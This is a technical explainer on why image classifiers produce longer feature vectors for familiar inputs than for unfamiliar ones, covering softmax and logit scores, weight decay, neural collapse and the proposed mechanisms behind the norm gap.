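# How training length, weight decay and closed-set accuracy affect the feature-norm gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs

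## Feature norms, logits and ways to measure the gap

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its earlier layers turn each picture into a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and a final linear layer turns that vector into one score per class. The feature norm is the Euclidean length of the feature vector. Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to produce longer feature vectors for pictures like their training data than for kinds of pictures absent from it, and a user can use this difference to flag unfamiliar pictures.

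Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) reported the feature-norm gap in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, after training a small network on handwritten digits and testing it on Devanagari characters. The gap raises three questions: how it arises during training, how longer training and weight decay affect it, and whether more accurate classifiers detect unknown classes better because of it.

### From feature to logit

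Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write a classifier in two parts. Everything before the last layer is a feature map h, which sends a picture x to the vector h(x). In many image networks the entries of h(x) are averages. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, describe the usual arrangement: the network produces a stack of spatial activation maps, and a pooling step reduces each map to its mean. The last layer holds a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class k. From these it computes the logit, the raw score of the class:

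z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Since a dot product equals the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, the same logit is also

z_k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖h(x)‖ × cos(w_k, h(x)) + b_k

that is, weight norm times feature norm times cosine, plus the bias. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this form to separate the part of a logit that comes from lengths from the part that comes from direction.

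In a classifier without biases, the feature norm scales all the logits of a picture equally. A feature five times as long gives logits five times as large, in the same order, so the predicted label doesn't change. The label depends on the cosines and the weight norms, while the feature norm affects only the size of the differences between the logits. The feature norm can therefore vary widely between pictures without reducing accuracy. If it is zero, every logit is zero and the classifier gives all classes the same probability.

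### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A familiar input comes from the training distribution and is usually a held-out test image. An unfamiliar input comes from a class or source absent from training. Closed-set accuracy is the share of test inputs from the known classes that the classifier labels correctly. It does not directly measure how the classifier handles unfamiliar inputs, because a closed-set test contains none.

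Two research fields, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection, study how to detect unfamiliar inputs. Open-set recognition deals with new classes. In one standard test, researchers train a network on six of the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The network must then separate images of those six categories from images of the other four, and classify the images it accepts. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, limit open-set recognition to semantic novelty and treat out-of-distribution detection as the broader task, which covers any shift, including low-level changes in the image. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the now usual names for the two kinds of change. Semantic shift occurs when new classes appear, as in a sharp photograph of a dog breed the network was not trained on. Covariate shift occurs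 when the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not, as in a blurred photograph of a known breed.

Benchmarks often mix new classes with new picture styles. Out-of-distribution tests usually take their unfamiliar pictures from a different dataset. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) point out that a network trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly of objects and animals) meets both new classes and a new style when it is given scenes from the Places dataset. Open-set tests can have the same problem. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a network trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks that must then reject bees and porcupines. It may reject them because of the fur and foliage in the pictures rather than because they aren't vehicles. This complicates interpretation of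 the feature norm, since a small norm could result from an unfamiliar class or only from an unfamiliar style.

### Scores of familiarity, and what the softmax does to the norm

A classifier turns logits into probabilities with the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The largest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the MSP as a simple score of familiarity, accepting an input if its MSP is high and flagging it if low.

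AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a score can be a poor estimate of probability and still work well for detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 91%, but real digits mostly scored even higher, and the AUROC was 90%.

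The main alternative is the maximum logit score (MLS), which is the largest logit before softmax. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends it as a baseline for large-scale detection. Vaze and colleagues adopted it for open-set recognition because unfamiliar inputs tend to have shorter features. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) gives a similar reason: the softmax may hide useful differences in the logits.

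The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can mask a large difference in feature norm. For example, if a feature direction gives logits of 1, 0.2 and −0.4 per unit of norm, with no biases, then at norm 3 the logits are 3, 0.6 and −1.2, and the MSP is about 0.904. At norm 10 the logits are 10, 2 and −4, and the MSP is about 0.9997. The maximum logit more than triples, while the MSP rises by less than 0.1.

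So the softmax compresses the norm information without erasing it. Lengthening a feature multiplies every logit by the same number, which changes the softmax output, whereas adding the same number to every logit would not. As the norm grows along this direction, the MSP rises until rounding makes it exactly 1. Vaze and colleagues correctly say in their main text that the softmax removes much of the magnitude information, but they overstate the effect in their appendix, where they say it cancels that information. Wang and colleagues likewise class the MLS as "magnitude aware" and the MSP as not, though the two differ only in degree.

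The squeeze harms the AUROC only if it changes the order of the inputs, which can happen when their features point in different directions. Suppose a second feature gives logits of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 per unit of norm and has norm 5. Its MSP is 0.9989. A feature along the original direction with norm 8 has a lower MSP, 0.9983, because its second-highest logit is closer to its highest. The MSP therefore ranks the shorter feature as more familiar, the reverse of the MLS ranking.

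Whether the MLS or the MSP works better has depended on the network. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network of 18 layers) trained on CIFAR-10 or similar small datasets, and found an average AUROC over ten benchmarks of 92.5% for the MLS and 91.6% for the MSP. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues found a wider margin with the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 87.0% for the MLS and 82.0% for the MSP. But in 2026, Hassan and colleagues found that the MSP did better on two newer designs, with 81.8% against 73.8% on Swin-B and 74.3% against 72.3% on ConvNeXt-B. They ran the MSP themselves but took the MLS figures from another paper, so the exact margins are somewhat uncertain.

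A high maximum logit does not prove that the feature is long. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports higher maximum logits for familiar inputs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP normally scales its features to unit length before it compares them, so a difference in its logits has to come from the cosines. But Nguyen and colleagues observed that unfamiliar inputs sometimes have long features, which raise their scores.

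### Weight decay, the terminal phase and neural collapse

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero at each training step. With learning rate η, loss L and strength λ, plain gradient descent replaces a weight w with w − η(∂L/∂w + λw). The λw term removes a fixed fraction, ηλ, of the weight's current value, so large weights lose more than small ones, and a weight stays away from zero only if the gradient keeps restoring it. The strength is usually small. Papyan and colleagues, for example, used 0.0001 on ImageNet and 0.0005 on smaller datasets. At a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a weight that received no gradient would still lose about 2% of its value in one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 128. Most such experiments also use momentum, which makes the pull roughly ten times stronger. Weight decay can reduce a feature's norm only indirectly, by changing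 the weights that compute the feature.

The terminal phase of training begins once the training error has reached about zero. Training can still be useful in this phase because it minimises a loss rather than the error itself. The standard cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and it stays above zero even when every prediction is correct. In the example above, if the top class is correct, the loss is about 0.10 at norm 3 and 0.0003 at norm 10, although the predicted label is the same, so longer features are one way to keep lowering the loss. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) to study this phase. They dated its start to a training accuracy of 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because wrong labels in the datasets can make 100% unreachable.

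They call the state that networks approach in the terminal phase neural collapse, and they documented it on seven datasets with three families of network. The features of training images from one class converge toward their class mean. The class means, measured from the average of all the features, approach equal lengths and spread out as symmetrically as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them tends to −1/(C − 1), which is an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 for ten. The weight vectors of the last layer line up with these centred class means, and the classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

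The centred class means of the training features span the class-mean subspace, which has at most C − 1 dimensions however many entries the feature vector has. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, note that full collapse is rare in practice, though its tendencies appear well before training ends. They add that some networks cannot fully collapse because their feature vectors have too few entries. The transformer ViT-B has 768, but the symmetric arrangement of ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs 999 dimensions. The definition of collapse doesn't fix the overall scale, so a collapsed network can have features of any length. It also describes only training images, so any claim about where unfamiliar inputs land needs a further argument.

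### Three measures of separation

The norm gap is the mean feature norm of familiar inputs minus that of unfamiliar inputs. The norm ratio is the first mean divided by the second. The AUROC of the norm uses the feature norm itself as the score of familiarity and asks how often a familiar input has the longer feature. It is easy to slide from one of these to another, and they can disagree. A made-up example with five inputs is enough to show it:

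| Feature norms | Norm gap | Norm ratio | AUROC of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar 6, 8, 10; unfamiliar 3, 7 | 3 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Every feature doubled | 6 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Every norm raised by 10 | 3 | 1.2 | 83% |
| Familiar 8, 8, 8; unfamiliar 5, 5 | 3 | 1.6 | 100% |

Doubling every feature doubles the gap but leaves the ratio and the AUROC unchanged, so a larger gap need not mean better detection. If the mean norms of familiar and unfamiliar inputs both rise during training and the curves move apart, the whole feature space may simply have expanded. The ratio is unaffected by such expansion, but it ignores the spread around each mean, and the last row of the table shows how much that spread can matter. The AUROC is the right measure of how well the norm separates the two kinds of input in practice.

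The gap was a misleading measure in the 2018 experiments by Dhamija and colleagues, where it shrank while detection improved. With ordinary training, their digit network had a mean feature norm of 94.9 on digits and 32.3 on unknown inputs, a gap of 62.6 and a ratio of 2.9. They then trained the network with a special loss, using handwritten letters as examples of inputs to reject. The means fell to 50.1 and 1.5, so the gap shrank to 48.6 while the ratio rose to 33. With a threshold on the softmax probability that let through 1% of Devanagari characters, the ordinary network accepted and correctly labelled 8% of the digits, and the retrained one 96%. The norm alone probably became a better detector too. A rough calculation from the reported means and standard deviations, which assumes the norms are normally distributed, gives an AUROC of about 97% for the ordinary network and above 99% for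 the retrained one.

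## Why training enlarges the features of familiar inputs

A network can lower the cross-entropy loss on a training image by turning the image's feature toward the weight vector of the correct class, or by lengthening a feature that already points in the right direction. The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature combines both changes. Its radial part, the part along the feature, shows whether the norm tends to rise or fall.

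### The radial part of the gradient

Take an image of class y. Its loss is −ln p_y, where p_k is the softmax probability of class k. A small rise in a wrong logit z_k raises the loss by p_k times that rise, and a small rise in the correct logit lowers the loss by 1 − p_y times that rise. Each logit is w_k · h + b_k, so the loss falls fastest when the feature h moves along

−∂L/∂h = w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k

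Zhou, Sun and Zhong (2021), in *FixNorm*, write this vector as a sum of steps away from each wrong weight vector and toward the correct one, with the probability of the wrong class as the size of the step. The radial part is the dot product of the vector with h/‖h‖. In a classifier without biases, w_k · h is simply z_k, which gives

outward push = (z_y − Σ_k p_k z_k) / ‖h‖

The push is the correct class's logit minus the probability-weighted mean logit, all divided by the feature norm. If the classifier has biases, the formula still holds when b_k is subtracted from each logit, except inside the softmax, which still uses the full logits.

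The earlier example had logits of 3, 0.6 and −1.2 at a feature norm of 3. The probabilities are about 0.904, 0.082 and 0.014, and the weighted mean logit is about 2.75. If class 1 is correct, the numerator is about +0.25 and the outward push is 0.085. If class 2 is correct, the numerator is about −2.15 and the inward pull is 0.72, more than eight times as strong.

The imbalance grows with the norm. At norm 10 in the same direction, the outward push for a class 1 image falls to 0.00027, about 300 times weaker than before, because the wrong classes have almost no probability left. The inward pull on a class 2 image rises slightly, to 0.80. Training therefore moves confident correct examples outward more and more slowly, while still pulling confident mistakes inward at full strength.

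Without biases, a correctly classified image always gets an outward push, since its correct logit is the largest and cannot lie below the weighted mean. A misclassified image gets an inward pull only if its correct logit is below that mean. With ten classes and logits of 1, 0.9 and eight zeros, the weighted mean is 0.37, so an image whose correct class comes second still gets an outward push. The class 2 image above gets an inward pull because its correct logit is below the mean. Its feature points in such a poor direction that lengthening it always raises the loss, and only turning it can help.

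So far each feature has moved by itself, but in a real network the images share weights, so a change that lengthens one feature tends to lengthen others. If one shared weight scaled every feature, the numerators would add up across images. At norm 10, a single class 2 image misread as class 1 would then cancel the push from about 3,000 correctly classified class 1 images with the same feature. Features can keep growing together only if the network fits nearly all of its training images, including wrongly labelled ones, as it does in the terminal phase.

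### Growth without weight decay

Once the network fits every training image, no finite weights minimise the loss unless something penalises their size. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a simple case, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on fixed features. The proof assumes that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector w* labels every training example correctly. At any finite weights, a small step along w* lowers the loss on every example. The gradient is therefore never zero, and gradient descent with a small enough step drives the loss to zero and the weight norm to infinity.

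The growth is slow because the gradient fades as the loss falls. When the gap m between the correct logit and its nearest rival is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and so is the size of its slope. A gap that grows at the rate e^(−m) satisfies

dm/dt = e^(−m), so m = ln(t + constant)

Doubling the training time adds about 0.7 to the gap, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.3. Training for 600 epochs, as Vaze and colleagues did, instead of 100 would add about 1.8 at a constant step size.

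Soudry and colleagues show that the full problem behaves the same way. For almost all separable datasets with several classes, the weights of class k are ŵ_k ln t plus a bounded remainder. The vectors ŵ_k are the smallest that give every training example a logit gap of at least 1, so the smallest gap in the training set grows as ln t. The direction of the weights settles while their length keeps growing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats this distinction between direction and length as essential.

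They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay. The norm of its last weight layer was 13.6 at epoch 50, 16.5 at epoch 100, 19.6 at epoch 200, 25.9 at epoch 2,000 and 27.5 at epoch 4,000. The norm doubled as the number of epochs grew 80-fold, which is roughly logarithmic growth.

The same run gives indirect evidence that the logits also grow on familiar images outside the training set. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss can rise while the error falls only if the model becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes, which requires larger logits. Soudry and colleagues predicted this rise in loss from the growing norm, and they advise against using validation loss to decide when to stop training.

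These are norms of the last layer's weights, and a theory with fixed features cannot explain why features grow. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) study networks in which every layer is trained. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its outputs by c^L. A plain network with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) is homogeneous if it has no biases, and L is its number of layers. Lyu and Li also assume that the network reaches 100% training accuracy and that the loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does. Their proof covers ReLU networks only for infinitely small training steps, and it covers ordinary gradient descent only for smoother units.

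Under these assumptions, the norm of all the weights together grows as (ln t)^(1/L). The logit gaps scale with the L-th power of that norm, so they again grow roughly as ln t, whatever the depth. The feature vector is the output of the first L − 1 layers, so it scales with the (L − 1)-th power of the weight norm. If the direction of the weights settles, nearly all the growth in the logits of a deep homogeneous network therefore comes from longer features. In a five-layer network, for example, the last layer grows as (ln t)^(1/5) and the features grow as (ln t)^(4/5).

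The logarithmic rate depends on a fixed step size. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that, for linear models, increasingly large steps can compensate for the vanishing gradient and greatly speed up convergence. Lyu and Li similarly raised the learning rate as the loss fell when training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After 9,000 epochs the training loss was below 10^(−800), which requires a logit gap above 1,800 for every training image. Ordinary schedules cut the learning rate late in training, which slows this growth further. The number of epochs alone is therefore a poor guide to how far the logits have grown.

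### The equilibrium under weight decay

Weight decay makes size costly and so gives the loss a finite minimum. To find where it lies, theorists use the unconstrained-features model, which drops all the layers before the last. The feature of each training image becomes a free variable, as if the network could place every image wherever it liked, and gets a penalty of its own. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, minimise

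mean cross-entropy + (λ_W/2) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) ‖H‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared norms of all the weight vectors and ‖H‖² is the same sum over all the training features. They include a penalty on the biases as well, but the biases turn out to be zero or equal for all classes, so they don't affect the result.

For K classes of n images each and features with at least K entries, they prove that every global minimum has the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse, with each feature pointing along the weight vector of its class. If the features have more than K entries, every other stationary point is a saddle from which the loss can still decrease, so gradient descent has no local minimum to get stuck in that isn't also global.

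This symmetry reduces the problem to one unknown. Let each weight vector have norm w and each feature vector have norm s. The correct logit is then ws and every other logit is −ws/(K − 1), because the cosine between two class directions is −1/(K − 1). The logit gap is m = wsK/(K − 1), and the cross-entropy of every image is ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)).

The two penalties add up to (K/2)(λ_W w² + nλ_H s²). Many pairs of w and s give the same gap, and the cheapest pair makes the two terms equal, λ_W w² = nλ_H s². With Λ = √(nλ_W λ_H), the total penalty of that pair is KΛws, or (K − 1)Λm. The quantity to minimise is therefore

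F(m) = ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) + (K − 1)Λm

Setting its slope to zero gives

e^(−m) / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) = Λ

The left side is the softmax probability of one wrong class. At equilibrium, then, each wrong class has probability Λ and the correct class has the rest, 1 − (K − 1)Λ. Solving for the gap gives

m = ln((1 − (K − 1)Λ) / Λ)

For ten classes, the gap is about 6.9 at Λ = 0.001 and 9.2 at Λ = 0.0001. It reaches zero at Λ = 1/K, where all classes have equal probability. For any stronger penalty, the minimum stays at zero weights and zero features.

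The proof by Zhu and colleagues contains the same function in another notation. They write the objective in terms of ρ, the sum of the squared weights, and show that it has a minimum at a finite ρ. In their solution, (ρ/(K − 1))√(λ_W/(nλ_H)) equals the gap m, and writing the objective in terms of m gives F(m). One line of the proof inverts the ratio of the two penalties, but the balance λ_W‖W‖² = λ_H‖H‖² from their lemma agrees with the one above.

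The equilibrium gap depends logarithmically on weight decay, just as the gap without decay depends logarithmically on training time. Making Λ ten times smaller raises the equilibrium gap by about 2.3, the same amount that training ten times longer adds without decay. A run with very weak decay may therefore end long before it reaches equilibrium. Label smoothing, which trains the network toward a probability below 1 for the correct class, caps the gap even without decay.

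The product of the two penalties determines the gap, and the scale is split between features and weights according to their ratio. The balance condition gives s/w = √(λ_W/(nλ_H)). The table shows the equilibrium for ten classes at several settings.

| λ_W | nλ_H | Λ | Logit gap | Norm of each weight vector | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
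| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00032 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weakening both penalties tenfold lengthens the features by only about 15%. Weakening the weight penalty alone shortens the features from 2.5 to 1.5, even though the logit gap widens, because large logits now incur less penalty when they come from long weight vectors than from long features. The fourth row has the same logit gap as the first, but its features are ten times as long. Weaker decay therefore does not necessarily lengthen the features, and its effect depends on which parameters it acts on. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) uses a similar calculation with a squared-error loss to explain a feature norm that hardly varies with weight decay.

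### Where real networks depart from the model

Real training penalises the weights of every layer but not the features. Zhu and colleagues defend penalising the features instead of the earlier layers' weights by noting that, for bounded inputs, those weights set an upper limit on the size of the features. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) repeats the argument. Zhu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 both ways. With the penalty on features, test accuracy was 99.57% on MNIST and 77.92% on CIFAR-10. With ordinary weight decay it was 99.60% and 78.42%, and the networks collapsed to a similar degree. However, these tests compared accuracy and the geometry of collapse, and an upper limit on the feature norm does not determine its value.

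Doubling every feature quadruples the feature penalty in the model, but it can raise the penalty far less under ordinary weight decay. For example, a homogeneous network with ten layers before the last can double its features by enlarging the weights of each of those layers by 7%, which raises their penalty by only 15%. The model also penalizes each image's feature separately, so four times as many images per class doubles Λ. Ordinary weight decay has no per-image term, because all images share the same weights.

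The logarithm survives this change of penalty. Suppose a homogeneous network of order L has the same gap m on every training image and a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on all its weights θ. Enlarging all the weights by a tiny fraction ε lowers the loss by (1 − p_y)Lmε and raises the penalty by λ‖θ‖²ε. At equilibrium the two are equal, so

1 − p_y = λ‖θ‖² / (Lm)

The probability left for the wrong classes is again roughly proportional to the strength of the weight decay, and the gap still grows roughly as ln(1/λ). But the numbers in the table do not apply to such a network.

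Normalisation layers are a more serious complication. Batch normalisation, which most modern convolutional networks use, rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread over the current batch of images. Multiplying the weights just before it by any positive number leaves its output the same, so weight decay cannot shorten features by shrinking those weights. Zhou and colleagues explain that weight decay instead changes the effective learning rate. A training step changes the direction of such a weight vector by an amount proportional to η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate, so smaller weights change direction faster. Zhou and colleagues removed weight decay from the convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 and held the total norm of those layers constant. After they tuned the learning rate for each method, ImageNet accuracy was the same as with decay.

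The last layer has no normalisation after it, so its scale does affect the logits. When Zhou and colleagues also removed weight decay there and let a single learned number set the scale, that number kept growing and accuracy fell. Their explanation is that large logits push the probabilities of the wrong classes toward zero, so the gradient fades and features still close to a class boundary stop changing direction. Capping the scale restored the accuracy. In a network of this kind, weight decay controls the size of the logits largely through the last layer, and the table's third row indicates that this need not shorten the features.

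The norm s in the formula is a feature vector's distance from the overall mean, whereas a detector normally measures its distance from zero. The two are equal if the mean is zero, as the formula assumes, but many networks end their feature map with ReLU units, which produce no negative numbers. Zhu and colleagues show that adding one common vector to all the features leaves the cross-entropy unchanged if the biases cancel it. If s is 2.5 and the common vector has length 5 and lies at right angles to the class directions, the measured norm is 5.6, mostly because of the common vector, which does not help tell the classes apart.

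The derivation also doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. The unconstrained-features model assigns a vector to each training image and has no function for computing the feature of a new image. Zhu and colleagues found that large enough networks collapse even on CIFAR-10 with random labels, where the training classes have no visual meaning. They also trained networks with three different optimisers and got the same collapse but clearly different test accuracies. The pressure toward long features applies only to training images, and its effect on any other image depends on how the earlier layers respond to that image.

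## Why unfamiliar inputs lag behind or shrink

Training can change the features of unfamiliar inputs only through the weights that the network also applies to the training images. These features may stay near their starting length while familiar features grow, or they may shrink. Either would produce a norm gap, and researchers have proposed mechanisms for both.

### Similarity to the training images

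Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out how fast the feature of any input moves during training. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the feature h(x) with respect to the weights, and let g_m be the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature of training image x_m. A small step of gradient descent on x_m changes the weights in proportion to −J(x_m)ᵀg_m. To find how far this moves the feature of another input x, multiply the weight change by J(x). Summing over all the training images gives

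dh(x)/dt = −Σ_m J(x) J(x_m)ᵀ g_m

The vectors g_m don't depend on x, so the features of two inputs move differently only because of the matrix K(x, x_m) = J(x)J(x_m)ᵀ, which measures how far the features of x and x_m respond to the same weight changes. If K(x, x_m) is close to zero for every training image x_m, the feature of x hardly moves.

The simplest case is a linear feature map, h(x) = Wx. K(x, x_m) is then the dot product x · x_m times the identity matrix, so training doesn't change the feature of an input at right angles to every training image. Multiplying an input's pixel values by ten makes its feature change ten times as fast. This is why Huang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs "with bounded norms", because a picture with extreme pixel values can have a large feature norm however unfamiliar it is.

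To measure how fast the features move, Huang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and used pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST as unfamiliar inputs. Before training, the last-layer features of both digits and clothes lay close together around one point. The digit features soon moved faster than the clothing features, and by the end of training they had spread far from that point while the clothing features remained near it. Huang and colleagues found the same initial concentration in a ResNet-34 given CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, and they describe it as usual for randomly initialised networks.

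The distance from the starting point also varied gradually. In a network trained on celebrity faces, it was smallest for non-faces and things that merely resembled faces, larger for poor pictures of faces, and largest for good ones. The pattern also depended on the layer. In a network trained on dogs, the early layers gave similar distances for dogs and other ImageNet photographs, whereas a network trained on CIFAR-10 separated house numbers from its own classes in every layer. Similarity here evidently includes picture style as well as class.

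Their detection scores are weaker evidence about the last layer. With FashionMNIST as the training set and MNIST as the unfamiliar set, the reverse of their roles in the speed measurement, their method reached an AUROC of 99.6%, against 77.3% for the maximum softmax probability (MSP). But this result doesn't isolate the last-layer distance, because the method combines distances from all layers, perturbs each test image to raise its score, and tunes its settings on 1,000 images from each of the two datasets.

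The speed equation is exact for infinitely small steps, so the features of the clothing images must move slowly because the sum is small. The sum can be small because the similarities are small or because its terms cancel. For example, if an unfamiliar image resembles the training images of two classes equally, and their gradients are equal and opposite, the two terms cancel and the feature stays still, however large K is. The LeNet experiment gives only total speeds, so distinguishing dissimilarity from cancellation would require measuring the individual terms.

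The equation also describes how far a feature moves from its starting point, while the feature norm is its distance from zero. A feature that starts at length 3 and moves by 5 at right angles to its starting direction ends at length 5.8. If it moves by 5 straight back through the origin, it ends at length 2. The speed difference therefore produces a norm gap only if features start near zero or familiar features move mostly outward. Familiar features probably do move mostly outward, because training pushes the features of correctly classified training images in that direction. The equation has no term for weight decay, so it can explain why unfamiliar features lag behind but not, in general, why they shrink.

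### New classes as hard examples

Vaze and colleagues offer a reason for shrinking based on the cross-entropy loss. They trained a small convolutional network on six classes of CIFAR-10, without biases in the last layer. A longer feature lowers the loss for an easy training image, but for a hard image, which the network may misclassify, they argue that minimising the loss leads to smaller logits for the wrong classes and hence a shorter feature. They suggest that the network is likely to treat images of new classes as uncertain too, which would give them short features.

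The part about training images is only roughly right. Vaze and colleagues write that with two-dimensional features, a network can reduce the wrong logits only by shortening the feature. But when six weight vectors surround the origin, some wrong logits are negative, and shortening the feature raises them toward zero. The network can also turn the feature toward the correct class. The radial gradient pulls the features of only some misclassified images inward, and it pulls none inward once a network without biases labels every training image correctly. This mechanism therefore has to act before the terminal phase.

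The argument extends from hard training images to new classes only by analogy. The loss on a hard training image's label produces the inward pull, but an image of a new class has no label in the training set and therefore no gradient of its own. Its feature can get shorter only if the weight changes that shorten the features of hard images also shorten it. In the speed equation, K(x, x_m) would have to link new classes more strongly to hard training images than to easy ones. Computing K between new-class images and each group would test this, but Vaze and colleagues report only the average norms of known and unknown test images, which other mechanisms explain equally well.

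New classes don't always look uncertain, either. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes a new class for a very similar training class. Vaze and colleagues saw a related effect in birds. They trained a network on 100 species and graded other species by how many visual attributes, such as bill shape, they shared with the training species. The maximum logit score (MLS) had an AUROC of 88.3% on the less similar species and 79.3% on the more similar ones. The MLS mixes norm and direction, so this is only indirect evidence about the norm. Still, it fits an explanation based on similarity to the training images better than one in which new classes are hard simply because they are new.

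### Missing features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that detectors of this kind respond to the absence of known features rather than to anything new in the image. They link the shorter feature vectors of unfamiliar images to fewer strongly activated entries.

For example, suppose a known animal activates 16 entries of the feature vector at a value of 2 each and leaves the rest at zero. Its feature norm is √(16 × 4) = 8. An unfamiliar animal that shares a quarter of those visual features activates 4 entries at the same value, so its norm is √(4 × 4) = 4. The norm can be smaller without any inward pull on unfamiliar inputs, because training has built units that respond to fur, wheels or wings, and a picture with few of these leaves most of the units inactive.

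Unlike the analogy with hard examples, this hypothesis implies that the detector should miss a new object when a familiar one appears next to it. The familiar object still activates its usual units, so the feature norm should stay large. If the familiar object filled only a small part of the picture, averaging over the picture would weaken the response, but the new object would add nothing to reveal its presence.

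Some evidence is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis but also with another explanation. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) compares unfamiliar inputs that differ in how much they share with the training set. With a network trained on MNIST digits, noise was easier to detect than handwritten Omniglot characters, which contain similar strokes. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, cropped fragments of other photographs were easier to detect than whole photographs reduced in size. The paper treats both results as complete agreement with the familiarity hypothesis. But the speed equation predicts the same results, since inputs with fewer familiar features should also have less similar gradients. Neither experiment measured feature norms.

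In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that absence is the only useful signal. Their attenuation hypothesis is that the small weights a network learns in its last layer help to separate the known classes, but also suppress entries of the feature vector that could distinguish known from unknown. A detector can recover the lost information by using the features both before and after multiplication by the weights. Detection got worse when the researchers removed either source from their method. The strict form of the familiarity hypothesis is therefore probably too strong for the feature vector, though it may hold for the logits, which come after the suppression.

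Another explanation for the shrinking, from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024), is that low-rank weight matrices in the earlier layers filter out unfamiliar inputs.

### Decay in the terminal phase

None of these mechanisms gives a rate, but Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) derive one for the terminal phase in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*. They study continual learning, in which a network learns one set of classes after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. They treat a forgotten class as unfamiliar, and their theorem covers any class absent from the current training data.

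The theorem splits each feature into a part inside the class-mean subspace and a perpendicular part at right angles to it. Let t₀ be the step from which the last layer's weight vectors span exactly the class-mean subspace, and let β_t be the squared length of the centred class means at step t. (The theorem calls β_t a norm, but the proof uses it as a squared norm.) For an unfamiliar class,

mean feature at step t = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) × perpendicular part of the mean at t₀

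variance at step t ∝ β_t + (1 − ηλ)^(2(t − t₀))

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and the second line holds up to constant factors on each term.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see from the speed equation with weight decay added, where θ stands for all the weights:

dh(x)/dt = −Σ_m K(x, x_m) g_m − λJ(x)θ

Each g_m is a combination of the last layer's weight vectors, which all lie in the class-mean subspace after t₀. Moving a training feature perpendicular to this subspace no longer changes the differences between its logits, so the loss gradient has no component in that direction. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that gradient steps don't change the perpendicular part of a feature and only weight decay does. They then approximate J(x)θ by h(x), because setting all the weights to zero makes the feature zero. Under this approximation, each step multiplies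 the perpendicular part by 1 − ηλ.

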